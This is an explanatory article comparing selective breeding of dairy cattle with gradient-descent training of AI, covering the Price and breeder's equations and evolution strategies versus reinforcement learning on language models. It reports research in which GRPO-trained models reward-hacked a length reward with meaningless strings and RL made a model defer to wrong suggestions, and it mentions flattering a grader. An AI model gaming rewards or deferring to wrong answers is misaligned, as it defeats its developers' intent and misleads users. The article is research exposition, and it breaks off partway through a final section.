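# Artificial selection across generations compared with gradient-based training of AI

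## What breeders do and what gradient descent does

In artificial selection, or selective breeding, people change a population of animals or plants by choosing which members reproduce. Farmers practised it for thousands of years before anyone understood inheritance, and it accounts for much of the difference between a wolf and a spaniel, or between a wild grass and wheat. Gradient descent is a method for training an artificial neural network, a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program measures the error in the network's output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers use variants of this method to train nearly all current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots.

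Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, cite breeding because it is the longest record of people shaping behaviour by selecting for results without being able to specify the mechanism. They disagree about whether that record is encouraging, and about whether AI training is more like natural selection, which produced humans with many aims besides leaving descendants.

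### One round of breeding

Dairy cattle make a good example because the industry measures so much and keeps the records. A round of selection begins with the phenotype, which is whatever people can observe or measure of an animal, such as its body, yield or behaviour. In the United States, field organisations and milk-testing laboratories run a national recording programme, according to the *Dairy Genetic Evaluation Glossary* from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB). The council turns the records into rankings. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the council evaluates more than 50 traits, including milk, fat and protein yield, how easily a cow calves, how readily she conceives, how long she stays productive and how well she resists udder infection.

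But the breeder wants to improve the genotype, the genetic material that an animal inherits and passes on, and the phenotype is an unreliable guide to it. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes, or because she had good feed and a mild summer. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* puts the heritability of first-lactation milk yield among Korean dairy cattle at 0.28. This means that just over a quarter of the variation between cows came from additive genetic differences, whose effects sum and therefore pass predictably from parent to calf. As a result, the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains, the offspring of exceptional parents are generally less exceptional than their parents.

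Breeders reduce the uncertainty by looking at relatives. Holstein Association USA's *Genetic Evaluations for Production and Type in the USA* describes a calculation that combines an animal's own records with those of its ancestors and progeny. For each trait, this gives a predicted transmitting ability, an estimate of what the animal will pass to its offspring. This is half the animal's estimated breeding value, since a calf gets half its genes from each parent. An index then adds up many of these estimates, weighted by economic value, to put every animal on a single scale. CDCB publishes four such indexes because a farm that sells milk for cheese and a farm that grazes its cows have different needs. It revises the indexes as traits and expected prices change.

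Breeders then choose the parents, and they select bulls much more strictly than cows. Farmers need most of their cows to replace the herd, whereas artificial insemination lets one bull father calves on farms in many countries. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements*, a review of livestock programmes, therefore attributes most dairy selection to the choice of bulls. *Can Nitrogen Excretion of Dairy Cows Be Reduced by Genetic Selection* models a New Zealand scheme with 4.95 million cows, of which 90 per cent produce the next generation of milkers. A million count as potential mothers of bulls, but breeders select only 2,100 of them, and their matings supply 300 young bulls for testing. A bull gives no milk, so breeders using this older system had to wait until his daughters were milked before they could judge him. In the United States, most matings now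 use bulls that breeders have judged from their DNA alone.

Farmers also decide which cow to mate with which bull. CDCB helps them avoid inbreeding by supplying figures on how much genetic material a cow shares with each bull on the market. It also reports on 27 recessive conditions, which appear only in calves that inherit the faulty gene from both parents, so that farmers can avoid mating two carriers.

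Breeders choose which animals mate, but not which genes each offspring inherits. When an animal forms an egg or sperm cell, the two members of each chromosome pair swap segments (recombination), and the cell receives one reshuffled member of each pair. Each calf therefore gets a different random half of each parent's genotype, and full sisters can differ a good deal. Mutation, a change in the DNA, adds a few new variants in each generation. Over short periods, breeders work mostly with the new combinations of existing variants that recombination produces. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Origin of Species* (1859) that "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up."

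Then the round starts again with the new calves. The generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born, determines how long each round takes. For American Holsteins in 2010, it was about seven years for fathers and about four for mothers. After five years of selection on DNA, it had fallen to about three years for the parents of bulls, five years for the fathers of cows, and 3.6 years for the mothers of cows.

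The gains from successive rounds of selection add up. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that the average American Holstein's annual milk yield rose 79 per cent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. The University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins without any selection since 1964, under the same management as a selected line. The unselected cows' yield did not change, while the selected cows followed the national trend, which suggests that better feed and housing do not explain the rise. At the generation intervals of 2010, forty years is only about seven rounds of selection.

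All of this is what Darwin called methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite goal. He thought a second kind, unconscious selection, had mattered more in the history of domestic animals. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from his own best ones. He doesn't intend to change the breed, but over centuries it changes. Darwin's best example was two flocks of Leicester sheep owned by Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess. Both men had bred for more than fifty years from the pure stock of the famous breeder Robert Bakewell without setting out to change it, and the two flocks came to look like different varieties.

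### One training step

A training step involves a single network and takes seconds or minutes, whereas a round of breeding takes years. Suppose the network is a language model and the input is the text "The cow gave ten litres of". The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. These pass through many layers of multiplication and addition, in which the weights determine the result. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for English and eight Indian languages that is fairly ordinary by current standards, with 31.75 billion weights and a vocabulary of 163,072 tokens.

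The actual next word in the training text is "milk". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. If the network gave "milk" a probability of 1 per cent, the error is about 4.6; at 50 per cent it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is zero.

The program then uses backpropagation to calculate, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly and the others stayed the same. It does this in a single pass, working backwards from the error through the layers. It averages the results over a batch of texts and moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. A setting called the learning rate controls the distance. The updated network then processes the next batch.

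Breeding has no equivalent of the backward pass. A farmer who sees that one cow gives more milk than the rest of the herd cannot tell from her yield which of her genes made the difference, and can only breed from the whole animal.

Small training steps can add up to a large change, sometimes by accident. Raj and colleagues had added new tokens to an existing model and wanted to adjust only the weights for those tokens, so they set the gradients from backpropagation to zero for the old vocabulary. But their training program, like most, also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, even when its gradient is zero. Over 8,000 steps, the old weights drifted by about 4 per cent, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell to 34 per cent, not far above guessing. The team fixed this by copying the old weights before each step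 and restoring them afterwards.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers apply this step in stages that differ mainly in the data and the source of the error signal. Pretraining is the first stage and usually the longest. The network typically starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. This follows the principle of maximum likelihood, in which the program looks for weights that make the real text as probable as possible. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats pretraining as the basis for all later stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but may not respond to a question with an answer. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee, a company that trains openly available models, used most of its computing time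 on pretraining and had to keep the later stages light.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same measure of error as pretraining, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers. The program raises the probability of each reference answer given its prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) counted only the tokens of the reply towards the error, so the model was not learning to imitate the questions. The project used this stage to teach the base model to mark where its reasoning ended and its answer began, which it had not done reliably. Steps are normally smaller than in pretraining. Arcee's learning rate, for example, never exceeded a tenth of its pretraining peak.

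In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs instead of copying a reference answer. Something scores them, and the program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes scores based on human preferences from scores that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs. RL is closer to breeding than the other stages are, because the score applies to a whole output and the method depends on differences between attempts. However, the attempts all come from one network, and backpropagation still uses the score to calculate a change for each weight.

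The stages can repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with a small round of supervised fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning on the RL model's best outputs, then RL again.

| | Breeding a dairy herd | Gradient training of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that changes | The population. Its mix of genotypes shifts, while each animal keeps the genotype it was born with. | One network, through changes to its weights |
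| Signal | Records of the phenotype, or a prediction from DNA, combined into one rank per animal | An error or score for the output, which backpropagation converts into a separate correction for each weight |
| Source of variation | Recombination at every mating, plus a few new mutations | The examples in each batch; in RL, also the differences between the model's own outputs |
| What the successor receives | A random half of each parent's genotype | All the weights from the previous step, slightly altered |
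| Number and length of rounds | About three to seven years each; some seven rounds in forty years of Holstein breeding | Usually seconds or minutes each; hundreds to many thousands in a single stage |

The row on variation shows the deepest difference. A breeder could not select among identical clones, however much milk they gave, whereas a single network can keep improving as long as its errors indicate which way to adjust it. The last row makes gradient descent look somewhat better than it should, because a training step responds to one batch of examples, while a round of dairy breeding draws on years of milking by many cows.

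### Choosing between whole models

AI developers also select in the way breeders do. They train several versions of a model with different data or settings, test them, and keep some. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, and go back to the one that did best. Raj and colleagues report making such choices throughout their model's development. They continued pretraining from a selected checkpoint of an earlier phase, and they trained a version of the vocabulary with 64,000 additions but did not adopt it. Late in the project they started two RL runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Compared with the model they had started from, the first gained 5.2 points on a combined measure of Indian-language ability and lost 1.7 points in English. The second, which had an extra reward for Indian languages, gained 14.6 and lost 5.4. The team released the first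 and kept the second as a research branch.

In choices like these, developers select whole models by their measured performance, much as breeders select bulls, although the models were produced by gradient descent. Training on a test's scores changes a model's weights in whatever way raises those scores, whereas using the test only to pick a model leaves every candidate unchanged and determines which of them has successors. The number of candidates limits the pressure from picking. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of four will on average be only about one standard deviation above the mean. But a company that builds each version on the last one its testers liked can repeat the choice for years, as the keeper of pointers did, without having decided what direction the line of models should take.

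## The breeder's equation and the gradient step

Breeders predict the result of a round of selection by multiplying the strength of selection by the amount of heritable variation in the herd. A training program adjusts a network's weights by multiplying the slope of the error by the learning rate. The two calculations have the same algebraic form, and recent papers derive both from an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970.

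### The Price equation

Price's equation gives the change in the average of any measurable quantity between one generation and the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the quantity, for example a cow's annual milk yield, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Relative fitness, w, is the number of offspring an animal leaves divided by the herd average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and yield, which is positive when animals with high yields leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference between a parent's yield and its offspring's, weighted by the number of offspring each parent leaves.

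Suppose four cows give 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 kilograms of milk and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 daughters. The herd's average yield is 5,500 kilograms. The mothers' average, counting each mother once per daughter, is 6,250, so the selection term is 750. If the daughters average 5,700, the transmission term is minus 550, and the herd has improved by 200 kilograms.

The equation only rearranges the definition of an average, so it holds for any population and any mechanism of inheritance, but it does not guarantee improvement. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies it to fitness itself and finds that average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low. At higher rates, copying errors can lower average fitness more than selection raises it.

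### The breeder's equation

To predict a result, breeders have to put something in place of the transmission term, which nobody knows until the offspring have grown up. They use heritability:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole herd before breeding. It is the same quantity as Price's selection term. The response R is the mean of the offspring minus that same herd mean. The heritability h² is the fraction of their parents' advantage that the offspring keep on average.

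Suppose milk yield in a herd has a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1,000 kilograms, and a breeder could measure it in bulls as well as cows. She keeps the best 10 per cent of each sex. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, a figure breeders call the selection intensity. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives selection intensities of 2.06 for the top 5 per cent and 1.27 for the top quarter. The selection differential in this herd is therefore 1,755 kilograms, and the expected response is 0.25 × 1,755, or about 439 kilograms per generation. Selecting only the cows and using bulls at random would halve the gain.

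The same chapter also gives the response as the selection intensity times h times the additive genetic standard deviation. In this herd, that is 1.755 × 0.5 × 500 kilograms, which again comes to 439. Here h, the square root of the heritability, is the correlation between an animal's own yield and its breeding value, so it measures how accurately a breeder can judge an animal's genes from its own milk yield. A breeder who judged animals by the records of many daughters might reach an accuracy of 0.9 and would gain 790 kilograms. This partly explains why American Holsteins gained about 5,000 kilograms in some seven rounds, or roughly 700 a round.

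The breeder's equation depends on conditions that Price's equation does not. The most important is that offspring must resemble their parents in a linear way, so that each additional unit of a trait in the parents adds the same amount to the offspring. Inheritance must also work the same way in sons and daughters. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an exception, using Coyne and Beecham's measurements of bristle number in fruit flies, in which sons resembled their fathers much less than daughters did. Suppose an experimenter chose fathers with two more bristles than average and mothers with one fewer. The parents' combined selection differential would be positive, yet daughters would be expected to gain 0.48 bristles on average and sons to lose 0.13. The equation is most reliable for the first few generations of selection from an unselected population. After that, selection has altered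 the genetic variance, and the response becomes much harder to predict.

### Several traits at once

A breeder selects whole animals, so every trait that affects an animal's chance of breeding is under selection at the same time. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande introduced the version of the equation for many traits in 1979 to study the relation between brain size and body size.

Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, derives the gradient form from the breeder's equation. Heritability, h², is the additive genetic variance, V_A, divided by the total variance of the phenotype, V_P, so R = h²S is the same as R = V_A × (S/V_P). S/V_P is the slope of the line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. This slope is called the selection gradient, β, so the response is V_A β. In the imaginary herd, V_A is 250,000 and each additional kilogram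 of milk raises an animal's relative fitness by 0.001755, which is β. The response is again 439 kilograms.

For many traits, the single numbers become lists and tables:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Now Δz̄ is the list of changes in the trait averages, and β is the list of the traits' selection gradients. Each gradient is the change in fitness when one trait changes and the others stay fixed. G is the table of additive genetic variances and covariances, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance off it. The covariances cause unselected traits to change along with selected ones.

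A selection gradient and a selection differential can have opposite signs. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes a study of 634 Galápagos finches measured in 1976, of which 15 per cent survived to the following year. The survivors had longer bills than average, so the selection differential for bill length was positive, but the selection gradient was slightly negative. The survivors were heavy and had deep bills, and such birds tend to have long bills too. Among birds of the same weight and bill depth, a longer bill was if anything a small disadvantage.

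LibreTexts also explains that β is literally a gradient if an animal's fitness does not depend on how common its type is. In that case, β is the slope of the logarithm of the population's average fitness with respect to each trait's average. Selection therefore moves the population uphill on a landscape whose height is average fitness. G determines how far the population moves in each direction and can turn it away from the steepest path.

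### The same calculation for a network

In plain gradient descent, the change in each weight is the learning rate times the slope of performance with respect to that weight. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, points out that this is Lande's form with G replaced by a table that has the learning rate in every diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. But his comparison matches an animal's traits to a network's weights, and weights are more like genes. Traits correspond to the network's behaviour, which is what a developer cares about. Comparing traits with behaviour takes one more step, which is not in Frank's paper and needs only the chain rule of calculus.

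Let θ be the list of an animal's genetic values, or of a network's weights, and let z be the list of traits that depend on them. The Jacobian, J, is a table with a row for each trait and a column for each gene or weight. Each entry is how much the trait changes per small change in the gene or weight. If β lists the value of each trait to performance, then Jᵀβ (J with its rows and columns swapped, multiplied by β) gives the value of each gene or weight, which is the sum of its effects on all the traits, each multiplied by that trait's value.

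In breeding, Σ is the covariance table of the genetic values across the population. Price's selection term gives the change in their averages as ΣJᵀβ. Multiplying by J converts a change in genes into a change in traits:

Δz̄ = JΣJᵀβ

In training, the step changes the weights by ηJᵀβ, where η is the learning rate. The same conversion gives:

Δz = ηJJᵀβ

The product JΣJᵀ is Lande's G. In the network, ηJJᵀ plays the same role, and JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. Two behaviours that depend on the same weights will therefore change together in training, much as genetically correlated traits do in a herd.

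Both formulas are linear approximations, accurate when a step is small enough, or a population uniform enough, that J is nearly constant. In breeding, they also assume that environmental differences are independent of genes and that offspring inherit the average of their parents' additive values. Because genes interact, and so do weights, J changes as the herd or the network changes and must be recalculated after every round.

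### Variation and slopes

The only formal difference between the two expressions is that breeding has Σ where training has η. In practice, this matters a great deal.

Suppose yield depends equally on two genes, but every cow in the herd carries the same version of one of them. The entries in Σ for that gene are zero, and even severe selection on yield changes only the other gene. Likewise, a farmer whose cattle all carry two copies of the horned variant cannot breed a hornless herd until a mutation or an outside bull supplies the hornless variant. A gradient step adjusts both weights in the equivalent network because it doesn't need existing differences. Frank adds that strong selection reduces variation in exactly the direction the breeder is selecting for, and that mutation takes time to restore it. A learning rate, by contrast, changes only when a developer, or a schedule the developer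 has set, changes it.

Variation has an advantage over a slope because it covers an area. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. Fitness is constant in the corridors, zero at the walls, and higher beyond the single exit. The slope in the middle of a corridor is zero, so plain gradient descent would not move. A population keeps spreading along the corridors by mutation while selection removes members that stray into the walls, and some members eventually reach the exit.

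Breeding and training also differ in how they find the slope. Selection estimates Jᵀβ implicitly, through the differences between the animals that breed and those that don't, and breeders never calculate it. The estimate is noisy because a herd contains a limited number of animals. In the imaginary herd, where yield has a standard deviation of 1,000 kilograms, a gene variant might be worth 20 kilograms of milk per copy. If half the copies of the gene in the herd are this variant, estimating its effect with a standard error of 10 kilograms would take records from about 20,000 cows. In a small herd, a slightly harmful variant can easily become more common through drift, the geneticists' term for such chance changes.

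Backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight on a given batch using about as much computation as a few forward passes, regardless of the number of weights. The slopes are exact for that batch, apart from rounding, but the batch is a sample of the training data. For a model with 31.75 billion weights, like the one Raj and colleagues trained, finding the same slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take 31.75 billion additional forward passes. Evolution strategies lie between the two methods because they estimate a slope by scoring many randomly altered copies of a network.

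### The information in a round of selection

A breeder can learn only a limited amount from choosing which animals to keep. Frank measures the size of a change in a population by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares one distribution with another. When a breeder keeps the best fraction p of a herd, each chosen animal's share of the parents is 1/p times its share of the herd, so the divergence is log₂(1/p) bits. Keeping the best half gives 1 bit, and keeping the best tenth gives about 3.3.

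This is the upper limit for the whole round, measured relative to the herd before selection. Scoring more animals makes the outcome depend less on luck, but it does not raise the limit. The information per animal scored is smaller still, since a decision to keep or discard carries at most 1 bit, and only 0.47 bits on average when the breeder keeps one animal in ten.

Much of the information also never reaches the genes. In the herd with a heritability of 0.25, keeping the top tenth moves the distribution of the parents' breeding values by only about 0.6 bits. The rest of the 3.3 bits reflects the chosen animals' good feed, health and luck.

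Text supplies far more information. If a network gave the correct next token a probability of p, seeing that token supplies log₂(1/p) bits, by the same formula. This is the network's training error on the token, expressed in bits, and it comes to 6.6 for a token given a probability of 1 per cent. If the tokens in a batch of a million average 2 bits each, the batch contains two million bits. Backpropagation uses every token to calculate the step, but the network learns only a small part of this information from a single small step.

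Reinforcement learning supplies much less information. When a program marks each attempt only as right or wrong, the mark carries at most 1 bit, however long the attempt, and backpropagation cannot add information about which part of the attempt made it right or wrong.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank generalises the shared form into what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

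The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric, M, is a matrix that rescales the force in each direction, as G and the learning rate do. The bias, b, is the sum of systematic changes that the present slope does not cause, and the noise, ξ, is the sum of random ones. Frank derives the metric, the force and the bias from the Price equation by rewriting its selection term as the covariance of the parameters times a regression slope and treating its transmission term as the bias. He adds the noise separately. As a population narrows to a single point, the regression slope becomes the ordinary gradient.

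He then shows how a wide range of methods fit the law, including Bayesian updating, in which a statistician revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses in the light of new data. Five of the cases are closest to breeding and to network training:

| Process | Metric (M) | Force (f) | Bias and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection in a population | Covariance of the traits among its members | Regression of fitness on each trait | Bias from changes between parent and offspring; chance changes as noise |
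| Gradient descent on all the data | One learning rate for every weight | Slope at the current weights | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | One learning rate for every weight | Slope estimated from a batch | Noise from the choice of batch |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature at the current point | Slope at the current point | None |
| Adam, a widely used training method | A separate rate for each weight, lower where recent slopes have been large | Slope estimated from a batch | Bias from the momentum of earlier steps |

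The scheme helps keep track of causes. Weight decay, for example, is a bias and not a force, so it kept changing the old vocabulary weights after Raj and colleagues had set the gradients to zero.

Frank describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis" and, at the end of the derivation, as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts." No experiment could contradict it, because M, f, b and ξ can together describe any change. He considers it useful because it lets researchers see what different methods have in common and carry ideas from one field to another.

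### What the shared form leaves open

Grimmer considers the law "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it can be used to classify the parts of a training method but not to determine whether any process of mutation and reproduction would produce that method. He tries to address this second question in his own paper. He shows that stochastic gradient descent and several related methods faithfully simulate evolution if the programmer adds random noise of one particular form, matched to the mutation rate and the change in the population's variance. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term.

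This is a stronger result than Frank's, but its conditions limit what it can establish about breeding. The proof covers organisms that reproduce without sex and inherit their parent's whole genotype apart from mutations, so it excludes cattle, which reshuffle their genes at every mating. A single training run in Grimmer's scheme also corresponds to one lineage, and recovering the behaviour of the whole population takes many lineages, each weighted by its success. Developers also don't normally add the noise that his scheme requires.

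Even if two processes had equations of exactly the same form, they could end in different places. LibreTexts compares simulated populations that start from the same points on the same fitness landscape and differ only in whether two traits are genetically correlated. Some reach the same peak by different routes, but one climbs a different peak. If changing G alone can do this to a population, then replacing G with ηJJᵀ could do it too. Breeding and training also differ in their starting points, their environments and what they reward, which are all inputs to the equations as well.

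An experiment on language models supports the same point about outcomes. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation to reinforcement learning by treating all the answers a model might write as the population. An answer's relative fitness is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before the update. The transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because the same answer has the same trait whichever version of the model wrote it.

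In one experiment, a small language model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only for correct answers. Each prompt also included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Models trained on suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or trained with no suggestions, were hardly swayed. The Price equation accounted for both results. In every condition, its final estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in the influence of wrong suggestions, on a scale where 0 means that a wrong suggestion has no influence and 1 means that it decides the answer.

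Soubki and colleagues call the equation an "accounting mechanism" and do not claim that it forecasts training. They could not have used it to predict which models would become suggestible, because calculating an answer's fitness requires the updated model. Both kinds of outcome came from the same equation, learning method and reward, and the only difference in training was how often the suggestions in the prompts were right.

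## Evolution strategies and gradient training on the same networks

Evolution strategies (ES) train a network by scoring randomly altered copies of it, without a backward pass. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel published early work on them in the 1970s. Researchers can give ES and a gradient method the same starting network, task and reward, so ES offer the most direct test of what changes when selecting whole individuals replaces calculating a gradient. Since 2025, several groups have run that test on language models with billions of weights, and their results partly conflict.

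### One round of ES

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, start from a pretrained model and repeat five steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight of every copy. The numbers come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.001.
2. Have each copy answer the training questions and give it one score. Each copy always writes its most probable next token, so differences in score come only from differences in weights.
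3. Normalise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. For each weight, multiply each copy's random number by that copy's normalised score, average the 30 products, and move the original weight by that average times a step size, α, of 0.0005.
5. Discard the copies and begin again from the adjusted model.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, N for the number of copies, ε for a copy's random numbers (before scaling by σ) and Z for its normalised score:

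θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

Suppose there are only four copies, and the random numbers for one weight are +1.0, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.8. The copies get 70, 50, 60 and 40 per cent of the questions right, which gives normalised scores of 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. The average product of random number and score is 0.67. Copies with a higher value of this weight did better, so the weight rises by 0.67 × 0.0005, or about 0.0003.

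Much of this resembles a round of breeding. Each copy in the population gets a score for its whole performance, and the score doesn't show which of the copy's billions of alterations helped. The step is a case of Price's selection term, the covariance between fitness and a trait. When α is half of σ, as it is here, the step equals the change in a herd where an animal with an average score leaves one offspring and an animal one standard deviation above average leaves one and a half.

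That rule gives a negative number of offspring to any copy more than two standard deviations below the average, which no farmer can do. In ES a bad copy is useful because the model moves away from it, whereas a culled cow contributes nothing to the next generation. ES also merge all the copies into one parent, which nobody has scored when the next round begins. Its 30 new copies get fresh random alterations of the same size as before, so selection never uses up the variation. A herd keeps many parents and passes on the differences between them, so strong selection can use up those differences.

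Genetic algorithms are closer to breeding in this respect. They keep a set of separate networks, discard the low scorers and copy the high scorers with new mutations, so each network has a line of descent that competes with others. Using mutation alone, Such and colleagues (2017) trained networks of up to about four million weights this way. Some ES variants instead change the shape of the variation. CMA-ES draws its alterations from a distribution with a full covariance matrix, which it adjusts during training to increase variation in directions that have raised the score. This matrix corresponds to Σ, the covariance of genetic values in a herd. For a model with four billion weights it would have 16 billion billion entries, so Qiu and colleagues use the same σ for every weight and no covariances.

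### Experiments before language models

Salimans and colleagues (2017) trained deep networks with evolution strategies and got results comparable to reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks and video games. The method was also easy to spread over many machines. Each machine can regenerate another's random numbers from their seed, so the machines need to exchange only seeds and scores, whereas gradient training has to send a number for every weight.

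Zhang and colleagues (2017) compared ES with stochastic gradient descent on a network of about three million weights and found that ES approximated it when the population was large enough. Lehman and colleagues (2018) identified a difference that remains when both methods work well. A gradient method improves the score of one network, while ES improve the average score of many altered copies of it. In a network of nearly 167,000 weights, ES found solutions whose scores fell less than those of gradient-trained solutions when the experimenters altered the weights afterwards.

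Whitelam and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied an even simpler process that uses one network instead of a population. The program slightly mutates all the weights, then accepts or rejects the mutation with a probability that depends on the change in error. Mutations go in random directions, but the accepted ones tend to reduce the error, and their movements perpendicular to the gradient cancel over many trials. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, when mutations are small enough, the average path over many independent runs is that of gradient descent. Any single run follows that path with random noise added.

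This result is more limited than it seems. The proof assumes mutations small enough that the error changes almost linearly across each one, and it describes the average over runs. A developer normally does one run, and the noise in that run matters a great deal in large models.

### Accuracy on Countdown

The ES experiments before 2025 used 10,000 or more copies for networks of a few million weights, and most researchers assumed the method could not scale to billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

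They compared ES with three reinforcement learning methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Dr.GRPO is a modified version of GRPO. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, and limits the size of each update. All the methods used the same number of scored answers. This table gives the percentage of 2,000 test puzzles that each model solved. One column shows the best of four GRPO and Dr.GRPO set-ups.

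| Starting model | Untrained on Countdown | PPO | Best GRPO or Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
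| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES won in every row of the table, using the same settings for all seven models. On standard mathematics tests, Qiu and colleagues compared ES with openly released models that other teams had tuned carefully, and they claim only that ES were competitive.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the comparison with Qiu's ES program and the GRPO program from VERL, a software library that Qiu and colleagues had also used for some of their GRPO runs. GRPO beat ES in seven of eight pairings of model and task, usually by three or four points. On Countdown with the 1-billion-weight Llama, ES reached 15.2 per cent, close to the 16.8 that Qiu and colleagues had reported, but GRPO reached 37.6, two and a half times their best GRPO figure. The studies differ in more than one way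 (for example, Abdi and colleagues report peak accuracy during training), but only the GRPO result changed much, which suggests that the earlier ES lead on this model was partly due to weak GRPO runs. GRPO is sensitive to its settings, which is a weakness of the method and also a reason to distrust any single comparison with it.

The two methods therefore look about equally good at learning a narrow task from right-or-wrong scores. Even that is surprising, because ES have no access to gradients. Qiu and colleagues don't claim to know why 30 copies are enough, but they suggest that only a few directions in a pretrained model's weights matter for fine-tuning.

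### The conciseness test

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, to look for side effects. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, regardless of whether the model's answer was right. For "What is the capital of France?", any five-character answer would earn the maximum reward, because "Paris" has five characters. The training set had two questions and the test set had eight.

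In some GRPO runs, the model learned to raise its score by writing short strings of meaningless symbols instead of doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. This happened when the penalty for departing from the original model's answers was weak or absent, and stronger penalties prevented it. ES produced no hacked runs even without such a penalty.

In the usable runs, with the reward normalised so that 1 is the best possible, ES averaged 0.889 or 0.919, depending on the settings, and GRPO averaged between 0.867 and 0.911. The ES models' answers stayed closer to the original model's, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.27 or 0.81, against 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO. Their rewards also varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008, against at least 0.038 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of these averages, which makes GRPO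 look better.

They give two explanations. GRPO draws each token at random, so now and then the model writes a nonsense string, gets a high reward for it, and becomes more likely to write it again. An ES copy writes its most probable tokens, so it produces nonsense only if the change to its weights has made nonsense its most probable output. ES also raise the average score of many models with similar weights, so a trick that works for only one exact set of weights adds little to that average.

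Both explanations concern how easily the search finds a trick. Neither implies that ES would avoid a trick that many copies can perform, such as flattering the person grading the answer. Qiu and colleagues make the broader claim that ES is "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking. Their evidence comes from one model, one reward and two training questions, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the mechanism.

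### A random walk through four billion weights

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) examined how the two methods changed the weights. They trained a Qwen model with 4.02 billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a passage, one after another, with 200 training examples for each. They ran GRPO without a penalty for departing from the original model.

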